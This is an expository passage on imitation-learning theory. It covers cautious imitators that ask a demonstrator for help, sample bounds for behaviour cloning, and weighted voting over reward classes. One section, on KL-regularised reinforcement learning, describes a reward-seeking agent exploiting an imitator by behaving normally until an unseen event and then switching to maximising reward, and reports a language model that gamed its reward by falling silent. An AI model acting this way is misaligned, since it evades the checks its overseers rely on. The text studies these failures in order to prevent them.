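1. It computes posterior weights from the actions that the demonstrator chose. Its own actions leave the weights unchanged.
2. It ranks the policies by weight and keeps those that pass a test with a parameter $\alpha$. The $n$-th policy passes if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of the first $n$. The policies that pass form the top set.
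3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives to it.
4. These lowest probabilities add up to less than 1 if the policies disagree. With the probability left over, $\theta$, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the candidates for one question give yes-probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 1/10, with posterior weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The first two pass the test, but the third fails because it has only 1% of the combined weight. Among those that pass, the lowest probability of a yes and the lowest probability of a no are both 1/3, so the imitator asks with probability $1 - 1/3 - 1/3 = 1/3$. If $\alpha$ were 0.001, all three would pass. The lowest probability of a yes would fall to 1/10, and the imitator would ask with probability $1 - 1/10 - 1/3 = 17/30$.

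Suppose 2/3 is the true value and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The probability of a no is 1/3 from the imitator plus $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13$ from the demonstrator, or 4/9, compared with 1/3 if she answered every time. The ratio is 4/3, which equals $1+\theta$. In general, whenever the true policy is in the top set, the imitator's own probability for an action is at most the demonstrator's, and asking adds at most $\theta$ times hers. So no action is more than $1+\theta$ times as likely as under the demonstrator, and an action she would never take still has probability zero.

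### Five theorems

Cohen and colleagues assume that the class is countable, that it contains the demonstrator's policy, and that there are finitely many actions. We write $|\mathcal{A}|$ for the number of actions, $G$ for the event that the true policy is in the top set at every step, and

$$S = \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

**Theorem 1** limits the questions:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \theta_t^3 \le S.$$

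The probability of asking therefore tends to zero, though the imitator may ask infinitely often. For example, if $\theta_t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the sum of the cubed probabilities would be finite but the sum of the probabilities would be infinite. The theorem implies that the expected number of questions in the first $t$ steps is at most $S^{1/3}t^{2/3}$.

The cube arises because the imitator learns only when it asks. If two policies in the top set always differ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ on a yes-or-no question, the imitator asks with probability $\varepsilon$. It needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ answers to tell them apart, and therefore $1/\varepsilon^3$ steps.

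The factor $1/\alpha^3$ comes from the proof. Cohen and colleagues first consider a learner that sees every action and averages over only its $n$ heaviest policies, and they bound its total expected squared error by $6/w+3$. Each policy in the top set makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the average in which it is the lightest policy. If the policy is far from the truth, then either that average or the one that stops just before the policy is also wrong, by at least about $\alpha$ times as much. Squaring the errors gives a factor of $1/\alpha^2$. The $n$-th heaviest policy has at most a share $1/n$ of the first $n$, so the top set holds at most $1/\alpha$ policies, which gives the remaining factor of $1/\alpha$.

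**Theorem 2** makes it likely that the true policy stays in the top set:

$$P(G) \ge 1-\frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

This theorem follows from Ville's inequality, because a policy with posterior weight above $\alpha$ always passes the test. Without it, the other theorems could hold for an imitator that had almost certainly stopped considering the demonstrator's policy.

**Theorem 3** is predictive convergence. If $\pi^i$ denotes the probabilities with which the imitator acts by itself, and $\alpha < w$, then

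$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\Bigl(\sum_a\bigl|\pi^i(a \mid h_{<t})-\pi^d(a \mid h_{<t})\bigr|\Bigr)^3\,\Big|\,G\Bigr] \le \frac{S}{1-\alpha/w}.$$

This follows from the first two theorems. When the true policy is in the top set, each of the imitator's probabilities is at most the demonstrator's, and the differences sum to exactly $\theta_t$.

The last two theorems compare what happens under the imitator with what would have happened if the demonstrator had acted throughout. They also require the environment and the demonstrator to be fair, meaning that neither reacts to whether a person or the imitator chose an action. For example, a client violates this condition if he quits on learning that a program picks his restaurants. Even a perfect copy of the demonstrator could not then reproduce her results.

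**Theorem 4** bounds the relative entropy of the first $t$ steps under the imitator from the same steps under the demonstrator, given $G$:

$$\mathrm{KL}_t \le \frac{S^{1/3}\,t^{2/3}}{(1-\alpha/w)^2}-\ln\Bigl(1-\frac{\alpha}{w}\Bigr).$$

The bound grows with $t$, so the two courses of events may eventually become easy to tell apart, but the divergence per step tends to zero. Relative entropy with the imitator as the first argument is large when the imitator causes events that the demonstrator would not. The imitator may still fail to cause some events that the demonstrator would have caused.

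**Theorem 5** concerns a bad event $B$ within the first $t$ steps. If $p$ is its probability when the demonstrator acts throughout, then under the imitator

$$P(B \cap G) \le \frac{t^2S}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2S}{27p}-3\ln\ln\Bigl(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}S^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\Bigr)\right)^{3}}.$$

The bound tends to zero as $p$ does, but only about as fast as $1/(\ln(1/p))^3$. Unlike results that bound an average loss, the theorem holds without a limit on how bad the event could be. Cohen and colleagues argue that this matters because people keep the worst events very unlikely, so an imitator that made them somewhat more likely could do great damage.

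### The agency experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on the travel agency, with all $3^{12}$ candidates equally weighted and $\alpha = 10^{-14}$. A client quits if some other set of four probabilities explains his recommendations more than 100 times as well as the probabilities he wants. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the demonstrator an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run, and no client quit. Clients call at three steps in eight, or about 12,300 times per run, so the demonstrator handled about 4% of the calls.

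A rough calculation accounts for this number. A policy that has 1/3 instead of 2/3 on one question drops out of the top set when it is about 46.5 bits behind, since $2^{46.5}$ is about $10^{14}$. This takes about 140 answers at a third of a bit per answer, or 420 for three clients. The slowest of a client's four questions usually takes longer than the average.

In the printed run, the record after 1,000 steps held 44 of the demonstrator's answers for client 2. The true probabilities of a yes for this client are 2/3 for vegetarian options, 1 for a star, 1/3 for unfamiliar specialities and 1 for an Instagrammable place. The demonstrator therefore answers no, yes, no, yes with probability $\tfrac13\cdot 1\cdot\tfrac23\cdot 1 = 0.222$. One policy in the top set has 2/3 for the specialities and gives this answer a probability of $\tfrac13\cdot 1\cdot\tfrac13\cdot 1 = 0.111$. It is 22 bits behind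 the true policy, or about four million times less likely, but still passes the test. A policy that also has 2/3 for the star would lower the figure to 0.074, but it is nearly 48 bits behind and fails. The imitator therefore gives this answer by itself with probability 0.111.

Repeating the calculation for the other possible answers, using the printed weights, completes the results for a call from client 2. The answer is always yes for the star and the Instagrammable place.

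| Vegetarian options, specialities | Demonstrator | Imitator by itself | Imitator and demonstrator together |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 0.222 | 0.074 | 0.214 |
| yes, no | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.391 |
| no, yes | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.144 |
| no, no | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.251 |

The imitator's own probabilities add up to 0.37, so it asks with probability 0.63. The combined probabilities are already much closer to the demonstrator's than the imitator's own are.

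### How strong the guarantees are

The theorems guarantee far less than the imitator achieved in the experiment. There are 17 possible actions at the agency (16 sets of four answers, and doing nothing), so $S$ is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. The bound on the expected number of questions is smaller than the number of steps only after $S$ steps. Until then, the imitator could ask at every step without violating Theorem 1. For a run of 32,768 steps, Theorem 5 gives a bound below 1 only for events with a probability below about $e^{-6 \times 10^{19}}$ under the demonstrator. The results that remain useful at this scale are Theorem 2 and the fact that, while the true policy is in the top set, the imitator cannot take an action the demonstrator would never take. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $\alpha$ unfortunate and do not know whether a better proof could improve it.

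The parameter $\alpha$ also has to be smaller than the true policy's prior weight, which the designer does not know. Suppose the class contains a policy that always books plain restaurants, with prior weight 1/2, and for every $j$ a policy that switches to starred ones at dinner $j$, with prior weight $2^{-(j+1)}$. With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator asks at each of the first 46 dinners, because a policy in the top set is about to switch. It never asks again, because the policies that switch later are too improbable to enter the top set. If the demonstrator switches at dinner 60, the imitator still books plain restaurants forever. Halving $\alpha$ would make it ask at one more dinner, but would increase the bound in Theorem 1 eightfold.

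The earlier remedy of comparing each policy's posterior weight with its own prior weight would protect the true policy here, but it would require asking at every dinner, because the policy about to switch would always pass. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the demonstrator act alone for a while at the start and treating the resulting posterior as the new prior. This usually raises the true policy's weight greatly, but it helps little if most rivals behave almost exactly as the demonstrator does during that time.

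If the class does not contain the true policy, the imitator can settle permanently on a wrong probability. Suppose the candidate probabilities for a question are 1/3 and 2/3, with equal prior weights, but the demonstrator answers by tossing a fair coin. Each answer moves one candidate's lead over the other up or down by one bit with equal probability. The imitator asks a third of the time until one candidate is 47 bits ahead, which takes $47^2 = 2{,}209$ answers on average. The other candidate then leaves the top set, and the imitator stops asking. It has now ruled out a candidate for good, as an elimination learner would, and it uses the wrong probability from then on.

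Even when all the conditions hold, the theorems do not guarantee that the imitator will identify the demonstrator's policy. The imitator queries the demonstrator only when policies in the top set disagree about the current action, so it never has to distinguish between policies that differ only in situations that no longer arise.

### Lowest probabilities as a limit on another agent

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, use the same imitator for a different purpose. Developers often train a language model to earn reward while limiting the relative entropy of its behaviour from that of an imitator of people, so that the model doesn't do things people would not do. The limit works poorly if the imitator is a Bayes mixture. The mixture is guaranteed to give non-negligible probability to anything the demonstrator is likely to do, but it may also give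 probability to things she would never do. If she never says yes, while the mixture and the trained agent both say yes 1% of the time, the agent's relative entropy is zero from the mixture but infinite from her.

An agent that seeks reward can exploit this gap. Suppose the class contains every program and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program there is a longer one that copies it until some event that has never happened, such as a call from a fourth client, and then switches to maximising reward. Both programs fit any record from before the event equally well. If describing the event and the new behaviour adds $\Delta$ bits, the second program keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first. Once the event occurs, the agent can therefore switch with a penalty that depends on $\Delta$ and not on how long the imitator has trained. More training makes such events harder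 to describe, but extremely slowly.

In an experiment by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The teacher's total relative entropy from the original model, Mixtral, was limited to 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The teacher learned to say little or nothing, because silence tended to produce empty replies, which earned a middling reward. A second language model judged the original teacher better than the 20-nat one in 88.7% of comparisons. The researchers note that the experiment supports only part of their argument, since the silent policy was simple for reasons other than earning a high reward.

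Replacing the mixture with the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives each action closes the gap in theory. While the true policy is in the top set, these probabilities are no larger than the demonstrator's, so any agent's relative entropy from them is at least as large as its relative entropy from her. Limiting the first therefore also limits the second. However, the agent must sometimes refuse to act and ask for help. The result still assumes that the true policy is in the class and that $\alpha$ is small enough, and nobody has yet found a practical way to approximate the imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues hesitate to recommend replacing the top set with a handful of trained models where errors could be catastrophic, because the handful might not include a plausible policy.

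### Relaxing the conditions

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers independent draws from a distribution that is missing from a countable class of candidates. The posterior weight then concentrates on the candidates with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. If the demonstrator says yes with probability 0.6 and the candidates are 1/3 and 2/3, a learner that sees every answer settles on 2/3 and keeps an error of about 0.07. If the demonstrator is a fair coin, the two candidates are equally close, and the posterior swings between them forever. The paper's bounds on the probability of harm, including those for dependent data, still require a true hypothesis with positive prior weight.

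Other researchers have replaced the assumption about the policy with one about values. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) assumes a class of functions that score actions, and requires one of them to preserve the comparisons its algorithm makes. In particular, that function must give the highest score in each state to every action the expert might take there. This is enough if the expert acts optimally in every state, but the paper shows that it is not enough otherwise. An optimal expert may still randomise, but only between equally good actions, so the result does not cover a demonstrator who makes mistakes. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) still assumes an approximate form of realizability, and lists this as a limitation. It credits Moulin and colleagues (2025) with imitating a single expert from recorded data without any realizability assumption.

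When the learner cannot reproduce the expert's behaviour, it has to make some mistakes, and it cannot tell from the demonstrations alone which ones are serious. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, conclude that the learner must interact with the environment to find out. They prove that the learner benefits from practising in states reached by good policies it can carry out, as well as in the expert's own states. For example, a robot that cannot walk a tightrope as well as the expert should also practise on routes it can manage. Access to the expert may not make up for the learner's inability to reproduce the expert's policy. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a learner that can ask for the expert's values at any state and action, and finds that realizability is crucial to whether the learner can use the answers effectively.

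*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that when some mistakes are irreversible, without further assumptions, any learner either asks its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The paper replaces Cohen and colleagues' countable class with any class of mentor policies that is learnable in the standard online model, where mistakes are recoverable. For such classes, as the time horizon grows, its algorithm's rate of asking tends to zero, and so does its regret, which is how far its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls below the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) adds the goal of earning reward, in environments that may have infinitely many states, some of them inescapable. Its algorithm mostly follows an ordinary learning method and asks for help in unfamiliar situations.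 The proof assumes local generalisation, which lets the learner apply the mentor's advice in one state to similar states.

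## What a finite number of demonstrations can teach

The bounds for the Bayes mixture and the cautious imitator apply to a single endless run. Most learners get a fixed number of separate demonstrations, train on them once and then act alone. How much reward they lose after $n$ demonstrations depends on their prior assumptions. They might assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known finite class, or make the weaker assumption that her reward function does.

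### Maximum likelihood

Suppose each demonstration lasts $H$ steps and is independent of the others. Foster and colleagues analyse the learner that picks, from a finite class $\Pi$, the policy under which the $n$ demonstrations are most probable. Developers train language models in the same way, by raising the probability of the next word. The environment's factor cancels as before, so the learner need not know it. With equal prior weights, the chosen policy is the one with the greatest posterior weight. In a single run, a policy chosen this way can predict badly for a long time. Learning from independent demonstrations is easier, because the next one comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones.

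To measure how far a policy $\pi'$ is from the true policy $\pi$, let $P'$ and $P$ be the distributions they give over whole demonstrations. The squared Hellinger distance is

$$D^2 = \sum_h\Bigl(\sqrt{P(h)}-\sqrt{P'(h)}\Bigr)^2 = 2 - 2\sum_h\sqrt{P(h)P'(h)}.$$

$D^2$ is 0 if the distributions are equal and 2 if no demonstration is possible under both. The last sum is the affinity from Kakutani's theorem. If the probability of answering "yes" is 1/3 under one distribution and 2/3 under the other, $D^2$ is 0.11 when a demonstration consists of one answer and 0.51 when it consists of five.

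By the earlier argument, the chance that $\pi'$ is at least as likely as $\pi$ after $n$ demonstrations is no more than the $n$-th power of their affinity, which is

$$\Bigl(1-\tfrac12D^2\Bigr)^n \le e^{-nD^2/2}.$$

If $D^2$ is at least $\tfrac2n\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)$, this is at most $\delta/|\Pi|$. Adding up the risks from all such policies gives the guarantee that Foster and colleagues use: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy satisfies

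$$D^2 \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

For the agency's 531,441 candidates and 99% confidence, 1,000 demonstrations bring $D^2$ below 0.036.

### From a close distribution to a small loss

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ over one demonstration, and suppose the total reward always lies between 0 and $B$. We assume for now that the demonstrator is deterministic, but she need not be optimal.

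Imagine the learner and the demonstrator facing the same clients and the same luck. Their runs are identical until the learner first does something she would not do. If $p$ is the probability that this ever happens, the learner loses at most $Bp$ on average. Any run that contains such an action has probability zero under her policy, so it contributes its whole probability under the learner's policy to $D^2$. Hence $p \le D^2$, and

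$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi) \le B\,D^2 \le \frac{2B\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learner's policy. Foster and colleagues state the result with larger constants, as $8B\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$.

Earlier analyses gave a bound $H$ times as large. They bounded the learner's average error rate per step, then multiplied by $H$ because one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. The two parts of this argument are tight in different cases. The error rate per step reaches its bound when mistakes are concentrated in a few demonstrations, while the factor $H$ is needed when they are spread thinly over many. Counting the demonstrations that contain any mistake avoids combining the two worst cases.

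If the total reward is at most 1, $H$ does not appear in the new bound. If each step can earn up to 1, then $B = H$ and the loss grows in proportion to $H$ instead of $H^2$. This comparison holds only if $\ln|\Pi|$ stays fixed. With 20 states and two actions, there are $2^{20}$ deterministic policies that use the same rule at every step, so $\ln|\Pi|$ is about 14. If the policy may use a different rule at each of 100 steps, $\ln|\Pi|$ is 100 times as large, about 1,386, which puts the extra factor of $H$ back into the bound.

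No method can do better than $H/n$ in general, even when there are only two candidate policies. Suppose that with probability $1/n$ an unusual client calls and stays for all $H$ bookings, and the two policies differ only in how they handle his bookings. For large $n$, he is missing from all $n$ demonstrations with probability about 37%. The learner then has to guess, and a wrong guess loses up to $H$ in reward whenever he calls, which happens with probability $1/n$.

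Letting the learner practise while the demonstrator comments on each situation does not remove this problem, because the client is just as rare during practice. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound of this order for learners with such access too, but they also construct cases where access helps greatly. In one, a state that the demonstrator never visits would reveal which policy she follows, so a learner that deliberately goes there needs only a few episodes. In another, her first action follows a very complicated random rule, but a simple second action repairs any mistake. A learner that can ask her what to do needs to learn only the repair, not the complicated rule it would have to learn from recordings.

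They tested the effect of episode length by training networks to imitate other networks of the same design, so that the class contained the demonstrator's policy. They scaled rewards to keep the demonstrator's average total fixed. Longer episodes did not noticeably increase the loss for a simulated walking figure or the Atari game BeamRider, but they did in a task of closing brackets in the right order. Measurements of the demonstrator networks' weights suggested that this was because longer strings of brackets needed a more complex policy.

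### Why random demonstrators can be harder to match

Suppose the demonstrator books starred restaurants with probability $p$, close to 1/2, and the client values either only starred restaurants or only unstarred ones, but the learner doesn't know which. If the learner books starred restaurants with probability $q$, its expected reward differs from the demonstrator's by $|p-q|$, and this difference is a loss under one of the two possible rewards. After $n$ bookings, the observed fraction of starred restaurants typically differs from $p$ by about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, so if the learner uses that fraction as $q$, the loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

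The squared Hellinger distance $D^2$ still shrinks like $1/n$ here, because for probabilities $p$ and $q$ near 1/2 it is about $(p-q)^2$. A small difference between two positive probabilities contributes to $D^2$ in proportion to its square, while any probability the learned policy gives to an action the demonstrator would never take contributes in full. The same guarantee on $D^2$ therefore gives a loss of order $1/n$ for a deterministic demonstrator but only $1/\sqrt n$ for this one.

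In general, the loss is at most $B$ times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two policies in the probability of any event. This distance is never more than $D$. With 531,441 candidates and 99% confidence, about 3,600 demonstrations are enough to limit the loss to 1% of $B$ for a deterministic demonstrator. For an arbitrary demonstrator, this argument requires about 356,000.

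Randomness alone does not cause the slower rate. With the two equally good bistros, a wrong estimate of the demonstrator's coin costs nothing. Foster and colleagues make this precise with a variance,

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(V^\pi_t(s_t)-Q^\pi_t(s_t,a_t)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

which adds up how much her own random choices change the reward she can expect. (The subscripts on $V$ and $Q$ are there because fewer steps remain as the demonstration goes on.) With high probability, the loss is at most of order

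$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{B\ln n\,\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The first term is zero if she is deterministic or randomises only between equally good actions, but it dominates if she sometimes takes a worse action by chance.

The variance $\sigma^2$ is at most $B^2$. With a reward of up to 1 per step, it can reach the order of $H^2$, so the learner may need on the order of $H^2$ demonstrations even to choose between two policies. If no single action changes the expected future reward by more than a fixed amount, $\sigma^2$ and the number of demonstrations needed grow only like $H$. Foster and colleagues prove a matching lower bound of order $\sqrt{\sigma^2/n}$, which holds with probability at least 1/8 for some demonstrator and reward. This is consistent with an earlier result by Rajaraman and colleagues, who obtained an average loss of order $1/n$ for random demonstrators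 with few states and actions. In the restaurant example, the observed fraction is correct on average, so the gains and losses cancel on average, but a learner that gets only one set of demonstrations still usually ends up with an error of order $1/\sqrt n$.

### When the class does not contain the demonstrator

If her policy is missing from $\Pi$, some loss remains however many demonstrations there are. For a deterministic demonstrator, suppose the best policy in the class gets a fraction $\varepsilon$ of her steps wrong. Foster and colleagues report that a learner that minimises wrong predictions can then lose on the order of

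$$BH\Bigl(\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}+\varepsilon\Bigr),$$

and that this is tight in general. They remove the factor $H$ for maximum likelihood by measuring the gap more strictly, with the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2 = \sum_h P(h)^2/P'(h) - 1$ between whole demonstrations. This is infinite if $\pi'$ rules out anything that the demonstrator might do.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, give a version that also covers random demonstrators:

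$$D^2 \le \frac{6\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} + 2\min_{\pi'\in\Pi}\ln(1+\chi^2).$$

For the earlier fair coin, with 1/3 and 2/3 as the only candidates, a demonstration of one answer has $\chi^2 = 1/8$. The last term is then 0.24, whereas the actual squared distance is 0.03. For a demonstration of $k$ answers, the last term is $k$ times as large. Since $D^2$ cannot exceed 2, the bound gives no information for demonstrations of nine or more answers. So a bound can depend on length even when $H$ does not appear in its formula, because the divergence between whole demonstrations may grow with $H$.

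Rounding creates another kind of mismatch. A steering angle can take any value, but a transformer outputs symbols from a finite list, so designers round the angles before training. Suppose the demonstrator steers by 3.4 degrees and the angle is recorded as 3. The training data include where the car went after a 3.4-degree turn, but the learner will turn by exactly 3 degrees when it drives. More demonstrations give a better estimate of how often the demonstrator chose an angle that rounds to 3, but they don't correct the 0.4-degree error.

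*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) gives two conditions under which such errors stay manageable. The first is stability, meaning that the effect of a changed action on later states fades. If the effect shrinks by 10% at every step, rounding errors of at most $\varepsilon$ can build up to at most ten times the immediate effect of one error of size $\varepsilon$, however long the drive. If it grew by 10% instead, the effect of a single error would be nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. The second is smoothness, meaning that similar states lead to similar probabilities for the rounded actions. Without it, a slight drift could change the learner's behaviour completely.

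Under both conditions, maximum likelihood on the rounded actions matches the known lower bounds on the number of demonstrations. Rounding adds a loss that grows only polynomially with $H$. A grid with narrow cells keeps every action close to its rounded value, while a learned code may be accurate on average over the demonstrator's actions and still violate the smoothness condition, which can cause a large loss. Cao and Xie also propose learning a model of the environment, which removes the need for smoothness.

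### Assuming a reward instead of a policy

A policy class has to describe how the demonstrator picks among good actions, but a learner may not need to know this to perform well. Joshi and colleagues therefore assume only that the demonstrator's reward function belongs to a known finite class $\mathcal R$. In their setting, a request $x$ arrives from a fixed distribution, the learner gives an answer $y$, and the reward $r(x,y)$ lies between 0 and 1. They have in mind language models trained on good answers, where a mathematics question may have millions of correct solutions that differ only in method or wording. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, and the demonstrator is always correct.

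One reward function allows infinitely many optimal policies if some request has two correct answers, because the demonstrator may choose between them with any probabilities. Even if she must choose uniformly from some nonempty subset of the correct answers, there are $2^k-1$ possible subsets for a request with $k$ correct answers. For ten requests with five acceptable restaurants each, a single reward therefore allows $31^{10}$ policies, or about $8\times10^{14}$. The logarithm of this number is only about 34, but it grows in proportion to the number of requests. A bound in terms of $\ln|\Pi|$ is therefore of little use for a learner that faces requests it has never seen.

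In the other direction, a small policy class yields a small reward class, because each policy defines a reward of 1 for answers in its support and 0 for the rest. If the demonstrator is optimal, every answer in her support is correct, so a learner's loss under the true reward is at most its loss under the reward defined by her policy. For optimal demonstrators, assuming a small reward class is therefore strictly weaker than assuming a small policy class.

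### How maximum likelihood fails

Suppose there are two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two candidate rewards. For every request, the first reward accepts only 0, while the second accepts both answers. If the first is the true reward, the demonstrator always answers 0, and no demonstration contradicts the second. The second reward is an overgeneral hypothesis of the kind that causes problems for learners in Gold's text model.

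Suppose the learner maximises likelihood over every policy that is optimal for one of the two rewards. It must then answer 0 with certainty to every request in the record, but its answers to other requests don't affect the likelihood. It may answer 1 to all of those, since the resulting policy is optimal for the second reward. With 1,000 demonstrations and 100,000 equally likely requests, this policy is correct for at most 1% of requests. The same construction works for any number $m$ of demonstrations, with $100m$ requests.

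This result by Joshi and colleagues is a worst case in two ways. They choose the set of requests after fixing the number of demonstrations, so the result does not show that the learner keeps failing on one fixed distribution as the data grow. Also, only some of the policies with maximum likelihood fail. The policy "always 0" is perfect, but it has the same likelihood as the failing policies, so maximizing likelihood does not favor it.

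A smaller policy class can make the learner perform worse. Suppose the request is always the same, and the learner considers one policy per reward, which chooses uniformly among the answers that reward accepts. One reward accepts a certain restaurant and 99 others, while the true reward accepts the same restaurant and 100 different others. The demonstrator always names the restaurant they share. Each demonstration has probability 1/100 under the first policy and 1/101 under the second, so after 1,000 demonstrations the likelihood favours the wrong reward by about 21,000 to one. Any number of demonstrations favours the wrong reward, and more data only increase the ratio. The learner therefore picks a correct restaurant only 1% of the time, although copying the demonstrator would always be correct. It fails because the policy class is misspecified and contains no policy that always names one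 restaurant.

### Voting and doubling

The learner can instead keep every reward that accepts all the demonstrations so far and give the answer that most of those rewards accept. In the example with answers 0 and 1, both rewards accept 0, so the learner answers correctly from the start.

If some answer is acceptable under all the remaining rewards, majority vote gives such an answer and is correct. If there is no such answer, the next demonstration removes at least one reward. The learner therefore makes at most $|\mathcal R|-1$ mistakes. Each mistake by the halving learner removes at least half of the remaining policies, but a mistake here may remove very few rewards, because the wrong answer and the demonstrated one can both be acceptable under the same reward. Joshi and colleagues construct classes in which majority vote makes about $|\mathcal R|/2$ mistakes.

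Their better rule also removes inconsistent rewards, but it weights the votes:

1. Every reward starts with weight 1.
2. The learner gives the answer with the greatest total weight of rewards that accept it.
3. After the demonstration, the learner sets the weight of every reward that rejects it to zero.
4. It doubles the weight of every reward that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's own answer.

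The demonstration shows one correct answer but not whether any other answer is also correct, so the learner never finds out whether its own answer was wrong. As a precaution, the doubling in the last step gives more influence to the rewards under which the learner has just done badly, in case one of them is the true one.

This rule makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal R|$ mistakes. To prove it, let $a$ be the total weight of the rewards that accept only the learner's answer, $b$ the weight of those that accept only the demonstrated answer, and $c$ the weight of those that accept both. The learner chose the answer with the most weight, so $a+c \ge b+c$, which gives $a\ge b$. The update subtracts $a$ from the total weight and adds $b$, and it also removes the rewards that accept neither answer, so the total never rises above its starting value, $|\mathcal R|$. The true reward accepts every demonstration,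 so the learner never removes it, and its weight doubles at each mistake. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which cannot exceed the total, so $2^M\le|\mathcal R|$.

For a class of 531,441 rewards, the limit is 19 mistakes, compared with 531,440 for majority vote.

A run with 16 rewards shows the difference. Five clients call in turn, and the learner books each one a plain or a starred restaurant. Under the true reward, all five accept only starred restaurants. The other 15 rewards are false, three for each client. Under each of those three, that client accepts only plain restaurants and the other four accept either kind. The three differ only in what clients who do not call would accept. The demonstrator books a starred restaurant every time.

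| Client | Rewards left | Votes, plain to starred | Majority books | Weights, plain to starred | Doubling rule books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 15 to 13 | plain | 15 to 13 | plain |
| 2 | 13 | 12 to 10 | plain | 12 to 11 | plain |
| 3 | 10 | 9 to 7 | plain | 9 to 10 | starred |
| 4 | 7 | 6 to 4 | plain | 6 to 7 | starred |
| 5 | 4 | 3 to 1 | plain | 3 to 4 | starred |

Majority vote is wrong all five times, while the doubling rule is wrong only twice, after which the true reward has weight 4 and wins the vote. Both learners remove the same three rewards after each booking, so only the doubling explains the difference.

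To turn the rule into a policy for new requests, the learner runs it once through $m$ demonstrations and saves the policy it was using before each one. For each new request, it picks one of these $m$ policies at random. Each saved policy is as likely to make an error on a new request as on the next demonstration's request, so the average chance of an error is at most $\log_2|\mathcal R|/m$, regardless of the number of possible answers. A learner that may offer $k$ answers and needs only one to be correct can multiply weights by $k+1$ instead of 2, choosing each answer to cover as much as possible of the weight left out by the earlier ones. It then makes at most $\log_{k+1}|\mathcal R|$ mistakes, which is nine for the class above if it offers three answers.

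The rule can do well without finding the true reward. With the two rewards that both accept 0, it always answers 0 and never determines whether 1 would also have been correct. It does well because it hedges against every reward still in the class. Its main drawback is computational, since a direct implementation stores a weight for every reward, and the number of rewards grows exponentially with the number of parameters that describe them.

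### Demonstrators who are sometimes wrong

The doubling rule removes rewards safely only if every demonstration is correct, because one wrong demonstration sets the true reward's weight to zero. Elimination fails in the same way when a demonstrator following a deterministic rule makes a mistake. Joshi and colleagues therefore reduce a reward's weight instead of setting it to zero. With a parameter $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the learner multiplies a reward's weight by $1-\gamma$ if the demonstration is wrong under that reward and by $1+\gamma$ if the learner's own answer is. For rewards between 0 and 1, the change is smaller when an answer falls only slightly short of the best available.

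For correct and incorrect answers, the earlier proof needs little change. The total weight still cannot rise, because the update adds $\gamma b$, subtracts $\gamma a$ and shrinks the rewards that accept neither answer. If the learner makes $M$ mistakes and the demonstrator makes $K$, the true reward ends with weight

$$(1+\gamma)^M(1-\gamma)^K\le|\mathcal R|.$$

Taking logarithms gives, for $\gamma\le1/2$,

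$$M\le(1+2\gamma)K+\frac{\log_2|\mathcal R|}{\gamma}.$$

Suppose the demonstrator is wrong in 100 of 10,000 demonstrations and there are 531,441 rewards. With $\gamma=0.3$, the learner makes at most 223 mistakes. A smaller $\gamma$ makes the learner less sensitive to the demonstrator's errors but slower to learn, so the best $\gamma$ depends on how often the demonstrator errs.

Let $\Delta$ be the demonstrator's suboptimality, the average amount by which her reward falls short of the best possible. She then falls short by about $\Delta m$ in total over $m$ demonstrations. Choosing $\gamma$ to balance the two terms, and no larger than 1/2, gives a policy whose average reward falls below hers by at most the order of

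$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{m}.$$

The learner needs an upper bound on $\Delta$ to set $\gamma$. It can always use 1, which gives the slow rate of $1/\sqrt m$. If the demonstrator is optimal, only the fast term remains, even if her choice among the correct answers depends on everything that came before. When a small policy class contains the demonstrator, maximum likelihood has nearly the same rate, with $|\Pi|$ in place of $|\mathcal R|$. Joshi and colleagues point out that Syed and Schapire's 2007 method already gives the $1/\sqrt m$ rate for reward classes, though it goes through the data repeatedly and lacks the faster rate for good demonstrators.

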